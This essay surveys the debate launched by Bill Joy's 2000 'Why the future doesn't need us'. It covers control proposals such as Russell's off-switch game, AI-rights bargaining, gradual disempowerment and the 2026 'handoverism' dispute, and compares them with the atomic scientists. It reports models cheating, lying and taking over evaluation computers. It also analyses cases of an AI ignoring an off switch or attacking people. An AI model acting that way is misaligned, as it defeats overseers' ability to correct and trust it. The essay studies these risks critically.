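# How to live with intelligent machines, and how cautious to be if they could end humanity

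## Where does the question come from, and what does it ask?

The debate about artificial intelligence (AI) and human survival is about how people could live alongside machines more capable than themselves, and how carefully anyone should build such machines if they might end the human species. Engineers, philosophers, economists and governments now take part, but the best-known early statement came from a computer designer, Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in the April issue of the magazine Wired. Joy asked whether the makers of the new technologies, given their power, should be working out how best to coexist with them, and whether they should proceed with great caution if human extinction was "a likely, or even possible, outcome".

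Joy was an industry insider who had co-founded Sun Microsystems and was its chief scientist. As a graduate student he had produced the software that grew into the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, and he later helped to design three microprocessor architectures. He insisted that he was not a Luddite, and he credited the Industrial Revolution with improving everyone's life. He became uneasy in the autumn of 1998, when he sat in a hotel bar while the inventor Ray Kurzweil told the philosopher John Searle that humans were going to become robots or fuse with them. Searle objected that robots could not be conscious. Joy had always thought of such talk as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record, and he then read darker forecasts by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the terrorist Theodore Kaczynski. He took his worry to Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, but was not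 comforted when Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them.

### Joy's argument

The essay is about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and robotics, in which Joy included intelligent machines. According to Joy, the products of all three can copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered microbe or a robot that builds robots can go on multiplying after its maker has lost control of it.

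Joy also thought the new technologies would put mass destruction within reach of small groups and even individuals. A nuclear weapon required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to need large-scale operations. Joy expected the new technologies to require only knowledge, without large facilities or rare materials. Governments had built the twentieth century's worst weapons in their own laboratories, but companies were developing the new technologies for profit, and he saw no profit in publicising the dangers. He thought this could go badly even if nobody intended harm, because each advance would look sensible by itself while the power accumulated.

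Until 1999, Joy expected physical limits to end the steady improvement of computer chips around 2010. Progress in molecular electronics, where single molecules serve as circuit elements, changed his mind. He now expected that by 2030 industry could build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought this was roughly human-level computing power and enough to make an intelligent robot possible. From there he saw "only a small step" to robots that make evolved copies of themselves.

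This is the weakest step in the argument, because having enough computing power is not the same as having a program that thinks. Joy recognized this, and wrote that in all his years of designing software and processors he had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine. But he still saw the fragility of software as a reason for caution, because a career spent struggling to make computers reliable had taught him that engineers overestimate their design abilities.

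Joy then considered how humanity might escape these dangers. Some people proposed leaving Earth and spreading through the galaxy. He asked who would be responsible for those left behind, who would be most of us, and he suspected that the dangers would follow the emigrants. Others proposed shields. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had imagined a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of tiny machines that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy replied that such a system could attack the biosphere itself, as an immune disorder attacks the body, and that the side effects of developing shields would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they guarded against. The remaining option was what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He cited the American renunciation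 of biological weapons as a precedent. He also wanted an ethical code for scientists modelled on the Hippocratic oath and inspections on an unprecedented scale, though he expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and trade secrets.

Joy argues by elimination, so he needs to consider every plausible option, but he considers only a few. He leaves out many measures between doing nothing and giving up a line of research, such as slower development, testing before release, and restrictions on who may use a technology. His case against shields is also uneven. He gives a specific reason why a nanotechnological shield might fail, but says little more about robotics and genetics than that similar difficulties apply.

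Some of Joy's premises have held up better than others. He thought a breakthrough in molecular "assemblers", machines able to build almost anything from molecules, was quite likely within twenty years, but nobody has built one. AI did advance, though mainly as software running in data centres and hardly at all as a robot species. His premise that knowledge alone suffices is only partly true of AI. Training a leading system takes enormous quantities of specialised chips, a physical requirement like enriched uranium for a bomb, but the finished system is a set of files that anyone who obtains them can copy. Joy had dismissed runaway copying on computer networks as a nuisance that at worst takes a network down, but those networks are where runaway copying of AI would happen.

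The essay quickly found a wide audience. Karin (2000), who directed NPACI, an American supercomputing partnership, wrote in July of that year that it was "getting a lot of buzz" and that Joy had repeated his concerns on CNN and at meetings of the Aspen Institute. Introducing readers' letters about the essay, Wired claimed that members of Congress, President Clinton's inner circle, Nobel laureates and theologians had joined the discussion. Wired had an interest in promoting its own article, but the letters do show that respected people in computing took it seriously. Ed Lazowska, who chaired computer science at the University of Washington, called it extraordinary. Scott McNealy, the chief executive of Sun, where Joy also worked, wrote that given Joy's record, perhaps everyone should spend more time on the issues.

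Others were unpersuaded, and some called the essay neo-Luddite. The futurist Max More answered in May 2000 that relinquishment was unworkable, and that people who chose to enhance their abilities would lose none of their humanity. A year later John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid accused Joy of tunnel vision, because he had predicted how the technology would develop but left out how society would respond. That is a fair criticism of his forecast, but it weakens the questions less, because asking them is one way a society responds.

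### Two earlier warnings

Joy was far from the first to raise the alarm. In May 1951 BBC Radio broadcast Turing (1951), *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk by the British mathematician Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science. Most of it argues that a suitably programmed computer could deserve to be called a brain. Near the end Turing discussed why people dislike the idea. He said a thinking machine might be cleverer than its makers, "and then where should we be?" Even if people kept the upper hand, for instance by switching the machines off at the right moments, the species would feel "greatly humbled". He thought the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, and called it "remote but not astronomically remote". In a second talk from about the same time, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), written for a BBC discussion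 programme, he went further and said we should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave a more technical warning. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in the journal Science, argued against the belief that a machine must remain under human control because humans made it. Wiener's evidence was a checkers program that adjusted its strategy from the record of past games. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, it could beat the man who had written it.

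According to Wiener, two dangers follow. The first is that a machine may act faster than people can understand what it is doing, so that they learn too late that they should have used the off switch that gave Turing's listeners some comfort. The second is that a machine may carry out its instructions literally, even when the result is not what its owner wants. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He concluded that people who start a fast and irrevocable process had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

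Neither man's argument depends on self-copying robots or malicious individuals. Wiener's machines do what people told them to do, at a pace people cannot match. Much of the present concern about AI comes more directly from Wiener than from Joy.

### What the question asks

Joy's two questions are distinct. How to live with very capable machines is partly a question of what arrangement would be good: who makes the decisions, who owns the machines, and what is left for people to do. This question arises even when nobody's survival is in doubt, as in Turing's case of a species humbled by its machines but still able to switch them off.

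The question is whether the possibility of extinction changes what people are permitted to do. Joy's phrase "likely, or even possible" combines two conditions that deserve different answers. Few people would defend a project that was likely to kill everyone. But one can imagine almost any powerful technology ending humanity, and a rule against everything that might conceivably do so would forbid a great deal, perhaps including some of the protective measures. Joy named no threshold, so anyone who wants to act on Joy's advice has to decide how probable extinction must be before the advice applies, and what "great caution" consists of.

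Both questions depend on what people would give up by holding back. Joy acknowledged that the same technologies could cure most diseases and lengthen lives, but he thought people could do without some of these benefits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom focuses on this loss in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). To those who say that everyone dies if anyone builds a superintelligent machine, he replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it, because everyone alive will die anyway and such a machine might cure ageing. The obvious objection is that humanity carries on when individuals die. Much of the disagreement about caution depends on whether people are thinking of the deaths of individuals or the end of humanity.

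Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. A chess program that beats every human player does not qualify, since it can do nothing else. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower threshold, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a capable person can. Writers draw the line in different places, and Bostrom declines to draw it at all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) answers a critic who doubts that it makes sense to discuss something nobody can yet picture. The paper points out that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger. This shows that a threat can be real before people can imagine it, but not that this one is likely. For that, the paper relies on authority, citing a 2023 statement in which many leading experts ranked the risk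 of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.

Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its makers, or humanity, intend. Wiener's bottle factory is a small example of failed alignment. The makers' intentions can differ from humanity's, and a system that faithfully served one ruthless owner would be aligned only with that owner.

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A permanent worldwide tyranny would therefore count, even if everyone survived. A world war fought with conventional weapons would not, however horrible, because humanity could recover from it. Researchers use "catastrophic risk" for a wider class of risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic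 AI Risks* (2025) includes several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order in this class, and treats existential risk as a subset.

The last pair of terms, transition risk and background risk, concerns time. Transition risk is the one-off danger of introducing a technology, and background risk is the danger that continues for as long as the technology is delayed. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) calls them step risk and state risk, and gives asteroid strikes as an example of the second. Bostrom illustrates the choice about superintelligence with a patient who has severe heart disease. The patient can have an operation that may kill him, or leave the illness untreated and face a small chance of dying each day. Even a small background risk adds up, so a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of extinction comes to about 9.5 percent over a century.

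A delay can lower the transition risk if people use the time to make the technology safer, but the background risk accumulates in the meantime. The comparison with surgery is imperfect, though. Bostrom grants that superintelligence may arrive through a long series of advances and releases, with no single moment at which somebody "launches" it. The comparison also assumes a patient who is plainly ill. Each living person is in that position, because each will die without some great advance in medicine, but whether humanity as a whole is in a similar position depends on how large its yearly chance of extinction is.

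### How capable AI systems are in late 2026

Joy was writing about machines that he expected around 2030, but the systems of late 2026 already do enough skilled work to make his questions practical. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take people, then finds how long a task the leading models can complete. It published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to a report in The Information that Faisal (2026) relays in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Models did much worse at work that calls for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none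 of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI is also speeding up its own development. After a review inside the AI company Anthropic, METR estimated on 5 November that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks nearly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that about 80 percent of the acceleration came from using AI in the research itself. The estimate is rough, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times for the speedup, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to take much of the estimate on trust. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks that such test results overstate what AI can do. He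 argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing far shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks suggest, though he still calls its abilities impressive.

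## What could coexistence with intelligent machines mean?

Joy asked how people could best coexist with their machines, but most of his essay is about what could go wrong. Others have described what coexistence might look like. People might keep control of machines that defer to them, live under machines that care for them, merge with machines, or trade with them as a separate party that has rights of its own. Some well-known researchers expect machines to replace people altogether, which would not be coexistence, and a few welcome the prospect.

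### People keep control

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell made the best-known proposal for keeping control of intelligent machines. Engineers usually give a machine a fixed objective, and Russell thinks this is the basic mistake. A machine that is certain of its goal has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. He would instead build machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but which start out unsure what those preferences are and must learn them from what people do.

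A small example shows why the uncertainty helps. Suppose a machine's action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. If the machine acts, the expected value is 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it proposes the action and leaves the off switch to the owner, who knows whether the action is welcome, the owner blocks the bad cases and the expected value is 6. A machine whose only goal is to satisfy the owner's preferences therefore has a reason to keep the switch working. Russell and three colleagues proved a general version of this result in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016).

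The same arithmetic shows that Russell's scheme works only while the machine still has something to learn from people's objections. Suppose the machine has become certain that the action is worth 10, and that the owner presses the switch by mistake one time in ten. Deferring is worth 9 and acting is worth 10, so the machine does better by ignoring its owner. This does little harm if the machine is right about what the owner wants, but if it is wrong, nothing in its design makes it stop.

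Another problem is that developers do not train the leading systems in this way. Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the standard method of training AI models on human feedback, discussed current methods in a series of lectures in November 2026. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) explains that these methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. In Christiano's main example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation.

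Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, hopes to use AI itself to keep people in charge. Well-behaved systems would monitor the others and stay far enough ahead to contain them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz liked Barak's account of this plan but points out in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) that it needs a cap on the speed of progress, which Barak does not know how to set. The plan also assumes that people can tell which systems are well-behaved, and Christiano's evidence makes that harder to believe.

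### Machines look after people

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, doubts that people can keep dominating machines much cleverer than they are. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he suggested that developers try to give AI something like a maternal instinct. The only case he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. The baby has this control only because its mother cares what happens to it. Hinton admitted that he did not know how to build AI with such an instinct. Fei-Fei Li, another prominent AI researcher, disagreed with him at the same conference and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

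For Hinton's arrangement to last, the care would have to survive every later change to the machines, including changes they make to themselves. Maternal care evolved over millions of years and still fails in some mothers. The comparison also leaves out that children grow up. A good mother overrules her child less as it gets older, but adults with superintelligent guardians would presumably never catch up with them.

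The arrangement could also disappoint people even if it worked as intended. In the passage that troubled Joy, Kaczynski imagined a kindly elite that uses its machines to meet everyone's physical needs, supplies wholesome hobbies and treats anyone who is dissatisfied. He thought that people in such a society might be happy but would have the status of domestic animals. His description would change little if the elite were machines.

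To test how much this loss should matter, the columnist Ezra Klein asks Americans to imagine a red button that would make China overwhelmingly the strongest power on Earth. In return, Americans would get new medicines, cheap energy and a life of luxury without work, but they could never take control back. Klein thinks AI's optimists are offering a more extreme version of this bargain, as he writes in *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, a Bulgarian translation of his New York Times column. His example mixes a loss of control with national rivalry, so someone might refuse the button for reasons that don't apply to machines. But it does isolate the permanence of the deal, which removes the hope people usually have of outlasting a government they dislike.

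### People merge with machines

Kurzweil thinks people can merge with intelligent machines instead of becoming their masters or wards. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, people gradually replace themselves with technology, eventually move their minds into it, and come close to immortality. Hillis was content with this, telling Kurzweil that he was as fond of his body as anyone but would take a silicon one if it let him live to 200. Elon Musk supports a more modest version. According to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he expects superintelligence to leave humans "like pet Labradors", and he backs linking the brain to computers so that people keep some advantage.

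Joy objected that a robotic existence would be unlike a human one in any sense we understand, and that humanity might well be lost along the way. He offered no argument for this, only his sense of what was likely. Hillis's remark that the changes would come gradually is a partial answer, since a person who replaces a failing part of the brain with a device that does the same job has not obviously died. But a long series of acceptable steps can lead to an outcome that people would have refused at the start, which is what Joy feared about technology in general.

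Even if the person survives, merging has to keep the human part useful. A brain that thinks at its old speed, attached to a machine that thinks much faster, may contribute very little, leaving the machine in charge. Merging could also divide people if only some could afford it. Joy had a similar worry about genetic engineering, which he feared might split people into separate and unequal species and so undermine the equality on which democracy rests.

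### People and machines trade as separate parties

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein suppose that alignment has at least partly failed, so that capable AI systems have goals that conflict with ours. Under present law, an AI system cannot own property or enforce a promise, and people may switch it off or retrain it whenever they like. Salib and Goldstein think this sets up a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

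In each cell of the table, the first number is the payoff to people and the second is the payoff to the AI. The numbers are illustrative, since only their relative size matters, in the sense of which is larger and not by how much.

| | AI leaves people alone | AI attacks people |
|---|---|---|
| **People leave AI alone** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **People attack AI** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

People can attack the AI by switching it off or changing its goals, and the AI can attack people by disabling or killing them. If the AI holds back, people get a payoff of 4 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If the AI attacks, they get 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. Attacking is better for people either way, and the same reasoning applies to the AI. So even if neither side is malicious, both attack and get 1, when each would have got 3 if both had held back.

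Salib and Goldstein would change both sides' incentives by allowing AI systems to own property, make contracts and sue for breach or injury. They doubt that a right not to be switched off would be enough on its own, because people would gain nothing from honouring it and an AI would have little reason to expect them to. Contracts, by contrast, benefit both sides. Each deal can be small, so neither side has to risk much by trusting the other, and each successful deal gives both more reason to protect the next one. AI systems would also need property rights, because they have no reason to earn something that anyone may take from them.

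Suppose trade with people is worth 5 a year to an AI, and it values each year's gains nine tenths as much as the previous year's. The stream of trade is then worth 50. If a successful attack would bring a one-off gain of 30 and end the trade, the AI does better by keeping the peace. But if people have less to offer and trade is worth only 2 a year, the stream is worth 20 and the AI gains more by attacking.

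The main weakness of Salib and Goldstein's proposal is that the gains from trade between people and AI could become very small compared with what AI would gain by attacking. The proposal relies on comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything, because the abler party does best to concentrate on what it does best. The principle is sound, but it doesn't determine how large the gains will be. Trade might therefore keep the peace while AI is moderately more capable than people and stop doing so later. Even a temporary peace could still be worth having if people used the time well.

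### Machines succeed people

Moravec, the roboticist whose forecasts alarmed Joy, expected robots to eventually replace humanity. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, holds a similar view. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that no single authority governs the world and can decide its future, that researchers will work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Sutton concludes that succession by AI or AI-enhanced people is inevitable, and he thinks people could choose to regard these successors as their offspring and be proud of them.

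The argument is weaker than it looks. States have agreed to limit weapons without a world authority, so the lack of one does not mean that nobody can restrain a technology. The fourth step also does not rule out intelligent machines that want to serve people, which is what Russell aims for. Even a sound proof that succession will happen would not show that it is good. For it to be good, the successors would at least need lives that matter to them, which they could not have if Searle was right that robots cannot be conscious.

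Some people think it would be good for machines to replace humanity. The writer Ginevra Davis calls humanity a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes her as the best account of this impulse and adds that Musk now uses the same word. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer who had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier, has overheard people there say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better took their place, but she does not think the view is common.

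### How coexistence could end without an attack

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses "AI takeover" for cases where AI systems seize power and people lose theirs as a result. People could also be displaced without any seizure of power. In a passage that Joy quotes, Moravec argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. He compared robots to the North American mammals that crossed into South America when the isthmus of Panama rose and, by his account, eliminated nearly all the native marsupials within a few thousand years. The comparison is slightly too simple, since the opossum, a marsupial, spread north and still thrives there, but Moravec's economic argument doesn't depend on it.

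Suppose that a person needs 10 units of energy a day, including the energy used to provide food and shelter, and that a machine can do the same day's work with 5 units. If machines are cheap to build, no employer will pay the person more than the price of 5 units, which is half of what the person needs to live. A higher energy price raises the wage, but it raises the cost of living twice as much, so the wage never covers it. Nobody has attacked the person, and comparative advantage still holds in the sense that they can find work, but that work doesn't pay enough to live on.

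The example leaves out work that customers want a human to do, such as performing or caring for the sick. Wages for that work could stay high, but only while customers have income of their own. The example also shows that the property rights in Salib and Goldstein's proposal, which may give AI systems a reason to keep the peace, allow those systems to bid against people for land and energy.

Kaczynski described another way people could lose control to machines. Joy called his crimes insane but saw some merit in his reasoning. Kaczynski thought people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better. People would not deliberately hand over power, nor would machines take it. Eventually the decisions that keep society running would become too complex for people to make. People could then no longer use Turing's off switch, because they would depend on the machines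 so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide".

Since January 2025, AI researchers have discussed a fuller version of this idea under the name gradual disempowerment. Its premise is that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they depended on people to function. AI could remove that dependence in all three at once.

The economic part works through competition. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, gives an example in *The Silent Consensus*, an essay on the company's website that presents his own views. He imagines a business whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can. If human involvement only slows the business down, its owners have a strong reason to hand control to the AI systems. When enough companies do this, the market may come to serve the demands of machines as much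 as those of people.

Governments have also depended on people. Rulers have needed soldiers and police to fight for them, officials to carry out their orders and workers to pay taxes, and any of these people could refuse. Dean Ball worries in *These Parchment Barriers* that autonomous weapons and revenue from data centres could let a state do without their cooperation. A state that does not need its citizens' labour has less reason to listen to them.

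Culture is the least concrete of the three. Stories and beliefs have spread through human minds, so ideas that ruined everyone who held them tended to die out. If AI systems produce most of what people read and watch, and provide much of their company, that check weakens. Governments and companies could use the same systems to influence what people want, which would make it harder for people to organise against the other changes. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux of the research organisation RAND asks how people would notice that they were losing their ability to decide.

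The outcome this theory describes could happen even if every machine did exactly what its owner asked, so aligning individual systems would not be enough to prevent it. Obedient machines could warn their owners and help them coordinate, and people who still own the companies and elect the governments can order a halt. But an owner who calls a halt alone loses business to those who do not. So far the theory is a plausible account of incentives, and nobody has shown how fast or how far the process would go.

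### Taxation, ownership and law

Moravec had an answer to his own argument, at least for a while. Real markets are not completely free, and he thought governments could tax the robot industries and support people "in high style". In the example above, each person falls short by 5 units a day. If a thousand people share an economy that uses a million units a day, a tax of half a percent would cover the whole shortfall of 5,000 units, provided that the people who need the tax still have the power to collect it.

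That condition is difficult to meet. Oil-rich states are a partial test, because their governments can live on revenue that does not come from their citizens' work. Many are autocracies. Norway is a democracy, but it was already a stable one when it found oil. This suggests that the safeguards have to be in place before the revenue arrives.

Ownership would give people an income they do not have to ask for each year. OpenAI has suggested a public wealth fund that would spread the gains from AI. *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You*, a critique of the document containing that proposal, objects that the document covers redistributing wealth after it has concentrated at length but has very little on preventing the concentration. It also objects that a fund does nothing to disperse control. The criticism seems right to the extent that a shareholder who cannot vote, or whose vote nobody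 has to respect, is in much the same position as someone living on a benefit.

Legal protections aim to limit control over AI directly. *Liberty by Design* argues that a country should assume it will one day elect a would-be tyrant, and should strengthen its checks and balances before it automates its army and executive. Dean Ball has gone further, according to *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI*, a hostile account of his Harvard lecture in The Harvard Salient. It reports that he wanted clearer limits on the power of AI systems and was open to restricting knowledge about AI to a trusted few, and perhaps to nationalising the industry. The student magazine complained that this would leave a monopoly in charge. That is a real drawback, because sole control of very capable AI by a small group is one of the outcomes the laws are supposed to prevent.

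### The dispute over "handoverism"

In the autumn of 2026, debate turned to whether AI companies intend to give up human control. Ball claimed in his October lecture that many people in the industry quietly expect human primacy to end, which he called the silent consensus. That same month, the essayist Scott Alexander defended part of the idea in *Against Against Handover* (2026). He distinguishes successionism, in which AI takes over at humanity's expense, from handoverism, in which people put their own interests first but conclude that aligned AI in positions of control would serve them best. He rejects successionism but finds handoverism plausible. He sees the state as a service provider and argues that if machines can provide the service better, people should let them.

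Alexander and Ball start from nearly the same observation. Alexander notes that would-be tyrants now need workers and soldiers, who can refuse, and that AI may soon replace both. Ball concludes that people must find new ways to hold power, while Alexander thinks it may become too dangerous to leave power with any person, even an elected president. Alexander's proposals range from limited measures to asking a godlike AI to arrange the world as it sees fit, once people are satisfied that it is fully aligned. Teslo replied on 11 November that it is unclear how anyone could ever establish that an AI is fully aligned, and asked where most of humanity would get to consent.

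It is uncertain how common this view is. Teslo thinks that 30 to 40 percent of AI safety people outside the companies hold some version of it, and a higher share of those in core positions inside, according to the analyst Michael Parekh (2026, in *AI*). These figures are impressions from a few weeks of conversation, and "some version" includes both people who welcome a handover and people who are resigned to one.

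On 25 November the news site Axios made the charge against Anthropic. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) cited unnamed sources who described a consensus among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also mentioned an old company slide describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The critics she quoted included two of Anthropic's competitors, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta.

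Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the same day in a post, which NDTV Profit reproduces. He called turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea" and said the old argument against autocracy applies to it word for word: people should not give up legitimacy and self-determination, even to get better decisions. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed. Mowshowitz found the post consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements.

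But Amodei's denial covered less than many of his critics fear. He distinguished governing the world from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug, and said his view on automating such tasks was mixed. In February he had told the New York Times that society would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI, though he has also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they decide less well. He now said that it might be right to slow or stop some uses of AI to protect jobs, and that he did not expect it to be safe for Anthropic's model Claude to build its own successors without meaningful human supervision. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling products that automate just as much.

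Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, observes that the two questions are becoming hard to separate, and Kaczynski's passage helps explain why. A society that automates enough tasks may hand over its government without ever deciding to. *Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes handing over decisions from handing over trust, either of which can happen without the other. For example, people might keep the formal right to decide while relying on AI advice they cannot check.

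This could happen first inside the AI companies. *machine organizations* calls it implicit handoff, where a company comes to use its own model for nearly everything in a way that outsiders cannot see. No executive would have to plan it or lie about it. So the public statements are poor evidence about how daily practice is changing, though they are decent evidence that no leading company openly intends to hand over government. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, has also disavowed the idea.

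Mowshowitz thinks the companies know that a handover is unwanted but have nothing better to offer, and he sums up their position as "The Plan is No Plan". The only better alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI. More modestly, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wants governments to require the companies to report how much of their own development work they have automated, so that outsiders can see a handover while it is still under way.

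## Why should the people who build a technology ask, and not leave it to others?

Outsiders mostly cannot see whether an AI company is gradually handing its work to its own models, but its staff can. Joy thought people in such a position have a duty to ask where their work is leading. Karin disagreed with most of Joy's analysis but agreed about this duty. He wrote that scientists and engineers who leave the question to ethicists and politicians are shirking a professional responsibility. In his view, that responsibility includes explaining the benefits of their work as well as worrying about the dangers.

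### What builders know, cause and can change

Builders often learn of a danger before anyone else. That gives them a duty to tell people, but it does not make them good judges of what to do about it. Joy thought that scientists commonly fail to understand the consequences of their inventions while caught up in the excitement of discovery. AI's builders have less of a head start than the atomic bomb's builders had, because Turing and Wiener warned the public long before anyone had built a very capable machine. But AI companies train and test their strongest models in private, so their staff still know things that legislators and voters do not.

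Builders also help to cause any harm their technology does, and people generally bear more responsibility for harm they help to cause than for harm they fail to prevent. Joy applied this to his own work on making software more reliable. He did that work because he believed it made the world safer, and he wrote that if he came to believe the opposite, he would be morally obliged to stop. But thousands of people contribute to a leading AI model, including investors and chipmakers, and nearly all of them could say that their own share made no difference.

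Finally, builders can change a design while it is still easy to change, whereas a parliament that first sees the finished product can do little except permit, restrict or ban it. But David Collingridge pointed out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people cannot foresee the need for change while a technology is still easy to change, and that by the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. Builders have the best chance of seeing the need early, although an employee can change only as much as the employer allows.

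### The atomic scientists

The physicists who built the atomic bomb are a good test of these arguments, because many joined out of fear that Nazi Germany would build one first, and that reason disappeared before they finished. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, left when he learned that Germany would not build a bomb.

Rotblat's unease had started earlier. In March 1944, he recalls in *Rotblat Account*, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. He decided to leave after an American intelligence team in Strasbourg found evidence late that year that Germany had no large bomb project, according to an obituary in The New York Review of Books. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a dossier that made Rotblat out to be a spy, conceded that it was worthless, and still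 forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve, officially because he was worried about his wife in Poland, and moved into medical physics. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

Rotblat talked with colleagues about why they had stayed on the Manhattan Project. Most often, they were curious whether the theory would prove correct. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. But he thought these people were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. If he was right, few people act on a danger, even when they know about it and are helping to cause it.

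Shortly after Germany surrendered in May 1945, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, met some physicists who felt that perhaps work on the atomic bomb should stop. He argued for continuing, so that the United Nations, which was about to be founded, would know about atomic weapons from the start. Joy finds this reason a bit strange and suspects that momentum mattered more, because the first test was near. The reason is better than Joy allows, because governments cannot agree to control a weapon they have never heard of. But a public demonstration would also have informed them, and in June Oppenheimer and three other scientific advisers told the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use.

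Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory disagreed. In *The Franck Report*, a secret report dated 11 June, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. They claimed no authority on policy, but wrote because they belonged to a small group who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware", and because they thought scientists could no longer disclaim responsibility for the use of their discoveries. They argued that the United States could not keep the physics secret or monopolize the world's uranium, and that other countries might need only three or four years to catch up. They also warned that a surprise attack on Japan would make it very hard to win anyone's trust for a treaty.

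The report did not change the decision. On 21 June the committee that advised President Truman reaffirmed that there was no alternative to using the bomb, according to Wikipedia's article *Franck Report*. Censors inked out parts of the report and in one place changed its description of the bomb from a million times as destructive as a rocket bomb to a thousand times.

The Franck Report's main forecast, that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for long, was right. The Soviet Union exploded one in 1949. The report also expressed doubt that the first bombs would break Japan's will to resist. Japan surrendered within days of the second, although historians still dispute how far the bombs were the cause. The report's judgments about physics seem to have been more reliable than those about war. It was written only five weeks before the first test, when scientists could still hope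 to influence how the government used the bomb, but hardly whether it would have one.

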